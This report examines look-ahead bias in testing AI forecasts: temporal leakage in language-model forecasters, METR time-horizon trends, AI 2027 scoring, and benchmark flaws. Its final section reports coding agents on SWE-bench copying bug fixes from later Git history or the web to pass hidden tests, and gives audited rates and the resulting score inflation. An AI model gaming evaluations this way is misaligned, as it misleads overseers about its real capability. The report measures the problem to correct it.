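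Questions written from news reports have a different bias, because journalists report what happened far more often than what did not. One benchmark asked, "Will a body be found inside a trash can" on a named street in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that benchmark's questions are too specific in this way, though they call this a subjective judgement. They also showed that weak classifiers could use such clues to answer its yes-or-no questions with over 80% accuracy.

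Wang and colleagues try to avoid this by using events that were on public calendars before 1 July, such as company results and central bank decisions. They set any numerical threshold, such as the 0.6% in the growth question, by applying a fixed rule to earlier figures. However, they acknowledge that some questions in their first release were written with the outcomes visible.

### Why the usual check for leaks fails

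*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a common check for whether a model remembers outcomes does not work. Testers compare the model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff, and conclude that it has been remembering if it does much better on the earlier events.

Researchers tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated training cutoff, so none of the outcomes should have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its Brier score with that of human crowds in each half. Relative to the crowds, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061, and would have failed the usual check.

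The stated cutoffs could have been wrong, as some of those in *FinCutBench* seem to be. Zhang and Stadie tested this by comparing the five models over the same period, and all five gaps collapsed together, which supports the stated dates. Their explanation is an effect they call recency, in which a model legitimately knows more about the world close to its cutoff and this knowledge goes stale. Recency produces the same pattern as leakage because both depend on the cutoff date.

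They also prove that no amount of data from the backtest can separate the two. For events before the cutoff,

observed error = honest error − leakage,

where the honest error is what the model would have scored using only legitimate knowledge. The backtest reveals only the left-hand side. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on events before its cutoff and 0.20 on events after it. Perhaps the earlier events were easier for it and nothing leaked, or perhaps its honest error was 0.20 throughout and leakage accounts for 0.08. Both explanations fit every forecast and every outcome equally well.

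Without further assumptions, the leakage in this example could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88 (1 minus the observed error). The top of that range is implausible, but even if we assume that the honest error was no worse than the 0.25 for constant 50% forecasts, the leakage could be anywhere from 0 to 0.13. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the honest error might have been higher on the earlier events and leakage might have lowered the observed error to the same level.

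### A faint memory is enough

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly to gain a lot from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked knowledge moves the forecast part of the way from the honest forecast towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

Here w is 0 if the model uses none of the leaked knowledge and 1 if it simply gives the outcome. The distance between forecast and outcome shrinks by a factor of 1 − w. The Brier score squares that distance, so the error shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)². The gain from leakage is therefore

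honest error × [1 − (1 − w)²] = honest error × w(2 − w).

Suppose a model that doesn't know the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If knowledge of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100% (w = 0.5), the forecast becomes 70% and the error falls to 0.09, a 75% reduction. With w = 0.3, the error falls by 51%.

The same algebra applies to leaks from searches. If it held uniformly across El Lahib and colleagues' questions, forecasts would need to move only about a third of the way to the outcome to produce the fall from 0.242 to 0.108.

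The formula also implies that leakage produces large gains only when the honest forecast would have been wrong and the training data covered the outcome well. If the honest forecast was 90% and the event happened, the error was only 0.01, so even perfect memory of the outcome could reduce it by no more than that. A backtest is therefore least reliable on surprising events, which are often the ones that make a forecaster look impressive. The formula leaves out leaked information that misleads the model, such as an early news report that turned out to be wrong.

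### Two ways to measure a leak

Zhang and Stadie use outside information to detect the leakage, because it can't be detected from the backtest's scores alone. One method checks for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further away, but memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so the size of the jump measures the leakage just before that date.

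The method assumes that the honest error changes smoothly and that the tester knows the cutoff. It applies only near the cutoff, so correcting the whole backtest requires a further assumption about earlier dates. It can also miss leaks. Some outcomes are practically settled before their official date, and training data often has little about the last few weeks before a cutoff, both of which make the jump smaller.

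The other method compares the model with a second one that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. If both models would honestly have found the later events harder by the same amount, then

leakage = tested model's rise in error − clean model's rise in error.

Suppose that from the earlier events to the later ones, the tested model's error rises from 0.12 to 0.20 and the clean model's rises from 0.17 to 0.22. The tested model's rise of 0.08 exceeds the clean model's rise of 0.05 by 0.03. Attributing that difference to leakage gives the tested model a corrected score of 0.15 on the earlier events. The clean model can have a higher error overall, as it does here, but timing must affect both models' errors in the same way apart from leakage. A much weaker clean model might have so little information about recent events that its error doesn't rise at all. The calculation would then attribute the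 full 0.08 to leakage, most of it wrongly.

### What the methods find

Zhang and Stadie tested both ideas by deliberately training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. They trained two copies of an open model on 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, including invented news stories about 988 questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that the stories stated the outcomes for only one of them. One story per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 stories by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 stories, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

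The jump method detected the leak at the right date but estimated its size as 0.052, when the true average gain per question was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The model learned to lean towards "no" in general, which made its forecasts on later questions worse and the jump larger. A jump is therefore better evidence that a leak exists than of its size. The usual comparison before and after the cutoff also distinguished the two copies, with gaps of 0.053 and 0.001. The experiment therefore supports the new methods but doesn't reproduce the failure of the old one.

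The methods also worked on older models known to have seen test problems. On programming problems with known release dates, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9 percentage points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its own. Neither rate fell significantly at the other models' cutoffs.

Tests of more recent forecasters mostly found no significant leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with other models and found no significant jump at any of the four models' own cutoffs. In a separate comparison with a carefully matched model, five models that had looked suspicious on the usual check showed no significant leakage. When the researchers deliberately compared against the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the leakage estimate for the main model rose to 0.055.

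The exception was GPT-5.5 when compared with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. In this comparison, its error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is fairly strong evidence of a leak, though the estimate uses 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other, and jumps of up to 0.048 appeared at dates with no cutoff.

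The negative results are limited evidence against leaks, because most of these tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 to 0.11 or larger. In *ForecastGym*, five current models trailed the prediction market by 0.018 to 0.046, so a leak too small for the tests to find could make a model appear to match the market.

Remembering an outcome also does not always help a model forecast it. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share. It was right for 87% of results published before its knowledge began to fade and 31% of those published after it had faded. But when the model forecast the same earnings from older financial data, its errors did not rise significantly more between the two periods than those of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model used for comparison. After their knowledge ended, four models did get worse relative to Qwen2.5-72B at ranking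 American shares and funds by their next month's return. Some of that decline might be due to recency, since an older model is the kind of weak comparison that Zhang and Stadie warn about.

### Models that have read nothing later

The most thorough way to keep later knowledge out of training is to train a new model on nothing later than the as-of date. *DatedGPT* consists of twelve small models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained on about 100 billion tokens that a web crawler had collected by then. Its developers also had to make new instruction-following examples, because ordinary ones may contain later knowledge. A current language model wrote these questions and answers using almost only words from the older documents, and a program rejected any that broke this rule.

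He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a similar series of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. As a check, they asked each model to complete lists of American presidents. No model gave the right answer for an election after its cutoff, but the models also got 16 of the 83 cases before their cutoffs wrong.

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date limits its capability. Training one *DatedGPT* model took only about 2,000 hours of computing on a single A100 chip, but the model has just 1.3 billion parameters. The *DatedGPT* models scored 23% to 24% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Models from He and colleagues won only 13% to 17% of comparisons with a small chat model from Alibaba that had trained on about 31 times as much text.

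Such models can help show how much of a published result could survive without leakage. He et al. used theirs to trade on news headlines and got a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its variability) of 0.95, against 1.76 for a larger ordinary model. They conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability is real. The comparison can't separate how much of the rest comes from leakage and how much from the larger model's greater ability. *DatedGPT* makes a cleaner comparison because its models are the same size. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when a model with an earlier cutoff processed each year's headlines, and 3.65 when the 2024 model processed them all.

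Neither series can measure how well a leading model forecasts, because the tester would be measuring a different and much weaker model.

### Archived pages and filtered searches

Leaks from searches are easier to prevent. FutureSearch has its agents collect 10,000 to 20,000 pages about each question while it is still open, and later tests allow searches of only those pages. This requires choosing the questions in advance. It also doesn't prevent leaks from training data, so FutureSearch can test its current models only on events from the few months since their training cutoffs. Testing on events from a year ago would require an older and much weaker generation of models.

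Wang and colleagues instead used a general archive of about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July, so they could write questions afterwards. Their search tool ranked pages using only statistics from the archive, which also removed the "wuhan" problem. They compared this with a live web search in which a language model screened every page for later information. The screening model had access to neither the question nor the answer, and it withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages.

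GPT-6 Astra's results correspond to Brier scores of 0.209 with no search, 0.180 with the archive, 0.174 with the screened web and 0.173 with both. Averaged over eight models, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the full benefit of searching. Since the archive cannot contain later pages, most of that benefit must be genuine. The archive did less well on technology, health and culture, where the best evidence is often on the websites of companies or regulators rather than in the news.

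On the small sample of 54 questions that had a market price, six of the eight models came close to the prediction market, and the best three scored slightly above it. The test also has little safety margin against leaks from training, because *FinCutBench* puts the end of GPT-6 Astra's financial knowledge in June 2026, just before the as-of date. Wang and colleagues argue that the models did not know the outcomes, because without search even the best model did only slightly better than forecasting 50% every time.

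Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, also filter the live web, but they give their filter the correct answer so that it can remove pages that reveal or strongly imply it. On 61 questions, filtering lowered five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Some of that drop may come from removing legitimate evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that the filter removed a genuine forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast had turned out to be right.

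Filtering can also make a model look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an article that pointed to the wrong outcome before someone updated it. A filter removes the updated article, so the model never receives the misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have read.

### Checking each claim

A tester who wants to use a current model on older events can instead check its reasoning for later information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a system called TimeSPEC that splits a model's explanation into single claims and finds out when each became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new explanation. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed.

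To measure leakage, they estimate how much each claim contributes to the forecast by adding and removing it in many combinations. They then calculate

leaked share = total contribution of the leaked claims / total contribution of all claims,

ignoring whether a contribution raises or lowers the forecast. On 1,942 questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of three models, date-filtered search gave leaked shares of 4.7% to 13.1%. With TimeSPEC they were 0.8% to 1.8%, and the Brier scores were worse by at most 0.015.

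The drop in performance was much larger on some other tasks, all run with one model, Qwen3.5-35B. Each task has its own score, with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Date-filtered search: score (leaked share) | TimeSPEC: score (leaked share) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank shares from December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Estimate basketball players' salaries | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
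| Predict US Supreme Court decisions | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Zhang and colleagues regard the lower scores as corrections. In their view, an analyst without hindsight could have scored 0.613 on the share ranking before the pandemic. That seems high, since a random ranking would average 0.5 and the pandemic drove share prices in those months. Some of the 0.113 above chance may well come from leaked knowledge.

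TimeSPEC can check only what the model writes down. The model that produces the final forecast still retains information about later events, which could push it towards the right answer even if it cites only old facts, much as Llama 2 mentioned supply chains but not COVID-19. The measured leaked share would miss this too, because it comes from the same kind of claim-by-claim check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked knowledge but does not remove it. The method also requires many extra searches and model calls for each question.

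For a leading model, the most trustworthy backtest therefore combines archived pages with questions about events after the training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that the gap between models' cutoffs and their release dates has been shrinking. If a tester leaves a margin of a few months after the cutoff, there may be no past events left to test a new model on. The tester would then have to wait for new events, as live forecasting contests do.

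## How have forecasts of AI capability been tested?

Most forecasts of AI capability extend a trend. Look-ahead bias can enter a test of such a forecast even when no language model makes the forecast, because the person who fits the trend already knows how the past turned out.

A forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to it and reads off the date at which the curve crosses a threshold. Suppose AI systems can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every seven months. If progress stays exponential, then

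months until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level).

Reaching a threshold of one working month, or about 167 hours, would take 7.4 doublings. That is 52 months if each doubling takes about seven months, and 30 months if each takes four. Raising the threshold to three working months adds 1.6 doublings, or 11 months at the slower rate.

A forecaster who already knows the past data can choose the starting date that gives a preferred doubling time, the curve that fits best, or the measure of capability itself. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), leading models' scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the 90% that experts reach. Somebody who builds a backtest today knows that MMLU became too easy to measure further progress and can pick a test that didn't.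 Nobody in 2020 could have chosen a test on that basis.

Researchers also run old models on tasks they wrote later. The best-known trend in AI capability starts in 2019 but was first published in March 2025, so a backtest that extends the trend from 2022 would rely on a measure that did not exist then.

### A backtest on 38 models

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the first group to predict the second, on the first two to predict the third, and on the first three to predict the fourth. This design, called an expanding window, is a form of walk-forward validation.

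The researchers began by comparing four predictors of a model's scores on six benchmarks. The errors are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.068 means a typical miss of about 7 percentage points.

| Predictor | What it measures | Error |
|---|---|---|
| PC-1 | A single summary of the model's scores on the other benchmarks | 0.068 |
| Elo | A rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers | 0.080 |
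| Training compute | The amount of calculation used to train the model | 0.102 |
| Release date | When the model came out | 0.146 |

PC-1 and Elo had the lowest errors, but neither can forecast alone, because nobody knows the rating or the other scores of a model that doesn't exist yet. Pimpale and colleagues therefore also tested complete methods that started from the release date or training compute, scoring them only on models that set a new record. Predicting PC-1 from the date and then the benchmark from PC-1 gave an error of 0.082. Using Elo instead of PC-1 gave 0.095, and predicting the benchmark directly from the date gave 0.125. Release date did better here than in the first comparison, probably because it can't distinguish weak new models from strong ones, and this comparison excluded the weak ones.

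The design keeps later scores out of each fit. Pimpale and colleagues also recalculated the weights in PC-1 using only the models available at each point. But they chose the benchmarks, the S-shaped curve and the straight line for progress over time when they could already see all the data. The leaderboard that supplied the scores dates from 2024, so any older model on it was tested some time after its release. Past Elo ratings are also hard to reconstruct, since a model's rating depends on the other models in the pool.

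### What happened to its predictions

Pimpale and colleagues also made forecasts for January 2026, using a method based on Elo ratings because nearly every leading model has one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, they expected the best publicly reported agent to reach 87% (one passage of the paper gives 85%). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%.

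The forecast missed by 6 points, less than the Elo route's typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest. That is encouraging because the forecast reached almost a year ahead, while some of the backtest's windows covered only two months, but it is one result on one benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might forecast too low because it ignored the new models that reason at length before answering, but this forecast was too high.

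A second forecast, of 54%, was for agents with a simple scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools. This forecast shouldn't be compared with the 81% because scores depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold in the forecasters' own tests, and 62% with the best public scaffold. Checking the 54% would require running newer models with the simple scaffold.

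Some of their other forecasts are so broad that almost no outcome would prove them wrong. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An outcome inside that interval would be weak evidence that their method works, though the width may accurately reflect their uncertainty.

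### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the trend that starts in 2019. The trend tracks the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to complete it, not the time the AI spends working. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

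Each AI system attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of h × 0.25^(1/β). METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months.

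GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizon estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on the method. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, which lowered them by up to 20%. Better results on short tasks can even lower the estimate. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve drop more steeply.

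The newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

### Testing on new tasks is not testing on new models

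Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well METR's curve predicts results on tasks not used to fit it. They divided 228 tasks into 79 families of similar tasks and split the families into five groups. They fitted the curve on four groups, predicted success on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. Holding out whole families matters because two tasks from one family can be nearly the same.

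METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible relationship shared by all 26 AI systems in their data. Both versions of their method had lower average errors on all 12 measures than their baseline, a version of METR's method. For most individual systems, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

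The main difference is in tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes, which are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a forecaster who counts doublings treats the two as equal because each is a tenfold increase.

This is a good test of the horizon but not of the forecast. Nguyen and Fithian fit all their curves without using release dates, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. To test the forecast, they would have had to hold out later models instead of unfamiliar tasks.

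Their method fits a shared relationship across AI systems, so results from 2026 models help determine the horizon of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That probably makes GPT-4's horizon more accurate, but a backtest dated 2024 would have to refit everything without the later models. METR's standard method doesn't require this refitting because it fits each system separately, and a new release leaves older horizons unchanged.

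### A competing curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted S-shaped curves to 15 of METR's horizons, the latest from November 2025. An S-shaped curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Their simplest version put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, after which growth should slow.

Ge and colleagues' curve fitted past data with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while they minimised errors in the horizon itself. They also tested each curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

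This S-shaped curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper. Its horizon of about 12 hours is far above the ceiling, and so is the 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks, although the bottom of the confidence interval is close to the ceiling. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, with its warning about estimates above 16 hours. METR had changed its task set in the meantime, which could explain part of the excess, but probably not a horizon several times the ceiling.

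Ge and colleagues mainly propose multiplying two S-shaped curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. The resulting forecasts are similar to those from METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026, then level off. METR's chart ended with Mythos in May, so the horizons can't show which curve was right. METR's later evidence from inside Anthropic, described below, points to faster progress in 2026 and counts against a plateau, though it is based on a different measure.

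Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own. Their paper does show that very different forecasts can fit the same 15 data points. METR had rejected S-shaped curves for a related reason. When the data cover only the rising part of the curve, small changes can move the ceiling enormously.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's choices almost automatically produce a steady exponential trend, because the fitted curve turns each extra solved task into a longer horizon and METR mainly adds models that it expects to set records. Those choices could help explain why the line keeps rising, but they don't determine how fast it rises, since METR doesn't use models' release dates to calculate the horizons.

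### When the measure changes

In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its task set with version 1.1, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The two versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they do not independently confirm the same trend, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

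Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven AI systems on both versions and fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon).

If the slope were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same amount and leave the doubling time unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, a doubling on the old version becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 5.8 months with no change in the AI systems.

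Suppose a forecaster used version 1.0 to predict a doubling every seven months for two years, and AI progressed as predicted. Horizons would grow 10.8-fold on version 1.0 but 17.6-fold on version 1.1. Scoring the forecast on version 1.1 would make it look much too cautious.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.02 to 1.39, and Costa treats the noisy old horizons as exact. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

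A revised measure can also introduce look-ahead bias into a backtest. Testing a forecast "as of" mid-2025 with horizons from version 1.1 means using tasks that METR selected later, after learning which tasks had faults and which lengths had too few tasks. The backtest should instead use the horizons published at the time as input. For scoring, METR or the forecaster could keep running the old tasks, or measure enough systems on both versions to convert horizons from one to the other. The old tasks will not remain useful for long, because the strongest models solve nearly all of them. Even version 1.1 was nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

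Costa's wider audit covers 62 AI systems and the public evidence about them up to 12 August 2026. Only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon, so a forecast of the horizon from compute would rest on those seven. All 35 systems with downloadable weights have a compute estimate but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate. The gaps aren't random, since every closed system from 2026 in the sample lacks a compute estimate.

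The same audit found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks favour some kind of ability, all 52 results could share the resulting error, so they can't confirm one another as 52 separate studies might. Costa chose the 62 systems for this analysis and does not present them as a census.

Costa recommends that a dated forecast state the benchmark version, how to convert between versions, the exact model and tools, and a backtest procedure fixed in advance. Stating the version alone would have prevented the mistaken verdict in the two-year example.

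### Revising a forecast and scoring it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has publicly scored its forecasts against what happened and issued revised ones.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario with many dated predictions. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, scored the predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

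The overall score also depended on how the predictions were combined. Averaging by category gave the 65%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain why they prefer categories, but they made that choice after seeing the results. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the overall estimate to about 75%.

They also compared progress on the 80% time horizon with two curves. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The published forecast's score is therefore 0.66. The 1.04 figure is useful evidence about the model behind the forecast, but readers in 2025 did not have that curve.

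In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Part of the change came from switching to METR's version 1.1 and from lowering the required time horizon from three years to one. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, regardless of any progress in AI.

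In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their measure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. That is a sensible reason, but forecasts that use different measures and thresholds do not form a track record unless somebody also keeps scoring the old forecasts.

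The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately and substantially slowed development. Three months earlier, the earliest forecast had been Kokotajlo's, which gave that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their main evidence was a METR study of Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI alone had raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level, since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7.

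This result can also be used to score an earlier forecast. In August, the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If the speed-up was real, that forecast's Brier score is above 0.92, close to the worst possible. However, this score covers only one question, which drew attention because the answer was surprising.

The outcome is uncertain too. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, METR's figure of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be under 10%, and the August forecast would not have missed. METR also removed from the public report the specific evidence for its view that growth in training compute does not explain the change, so outsiders can't fully check the result that moved the forecast.

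The new forecast has not been scored yet. Different methods in the same post give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, so some of them can be checked in 2027. It would help to define "substantial slowdown" now, because the forecast does not apply if one occurs.

### What a published curve is good for

Simple curves are still worth drawing despite these problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that extrapolation has worked reasonably well in related fields, for example in predicting the number of transistors on a chip, though it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A simple curve also has few parameters to adjust, and if it is published in advance, anyone can compare it with the results of every later model.

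METR's trend of time horizons doubling every seven months can be tested against later models. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, the trend gives about 4 hours 20 minutes for February 2026. Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, or 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks. The change of version may explain some of the gap, but the original trend was probably too slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling. This faster rate needs the same test on models released after it was published.

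Other simple forecasts do not have results yet. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend gives a rise of about 1.65 units by October 2028. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive. Every leading model released before that date can provide evidence for or against it.

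A forecast can also be hard to check because it reaches the limit of what a test can reliably measure. On 7 April 2026, before METR had tested Claude Mythos, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the model's scores on other benchmarks to predict a time horizon of 16 hours. METR published its estimate a month later, but it considers its measurements unreliable starting at 16 hours. The estimate can therefore show that the forecast was not far too high, but not whether it was correct or much too low.

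## How does later knowledge get into evaluation suites?

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. Later knowledge can enter it through the environment the tasks run in, the choice of tasks, repeated use of the same tasks during development, and changes to the pass mark after the results are known.

### Test environments that contain the answer

SWE-bench and variants such as SWE-bench Verified give a coding agent a real bug report and a copy of the project's code from before its developers fixed the bug. Hidden tests then check the agent's repair. The copy includes the project's history in Git, a program that records changes to code. In 2025 a report from Meta pointed out that this history could extend past the date of the bug report and include the fix, which an agent could find and copy.

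*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reproduces an example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, when it found the commit that had fixed the bug. It wrote that the fix was missing from its copy of the code, then produced an identical fix, including the explanatory comments.

At the time of the Meta report, SWE-bench's developers thought that only recent models had used the leak, and only in a small fraction of runs. Nobody had a reliable count, because the first search had been quick. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain later had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The auditor found that Claude took the fix from the repository's later history in 9% of attempts and from the public web in 57%.

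Jain then removed the history, restricted web access and ran the tests again:

| Model | Benchmark | Score with access | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
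| Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The leak also exaggerated progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 outscored Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points when both had access and by 6.0 points when neither did. Jain works for Cursor, which makes Composer 2.5 and promotes its own private benchmark, but Composer had the largest drop in the table.

Counting copied answers overstates how much copying raises scores. The auditor found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro used a retrieved fix, about 55 of its 87 points, yet its score fell by only 14 points. Opus could evidently solve most of those tasks without help. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for one leading model, which copied solutions from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

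Jain's figures combine the history leak with web access. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) blocks the web during its tests, so its comparison is better evidence about history alone. When later commits were removed, the largest drop among eight models was 8.0 points. An agent that always consulted the history could gain more. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) instructed four Qwen models to do so on SWE-bench Pro, and all four scored higher. Qwen3-Coder Next gained 21.1%, and its score fell to 43.4% once the later commits were removed.

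SWE-bench's developers have since removed later commits from its environments and did a further clean-up in early 2026, but Jain was using older copies. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but that benchmark's public environments could also contain later history.

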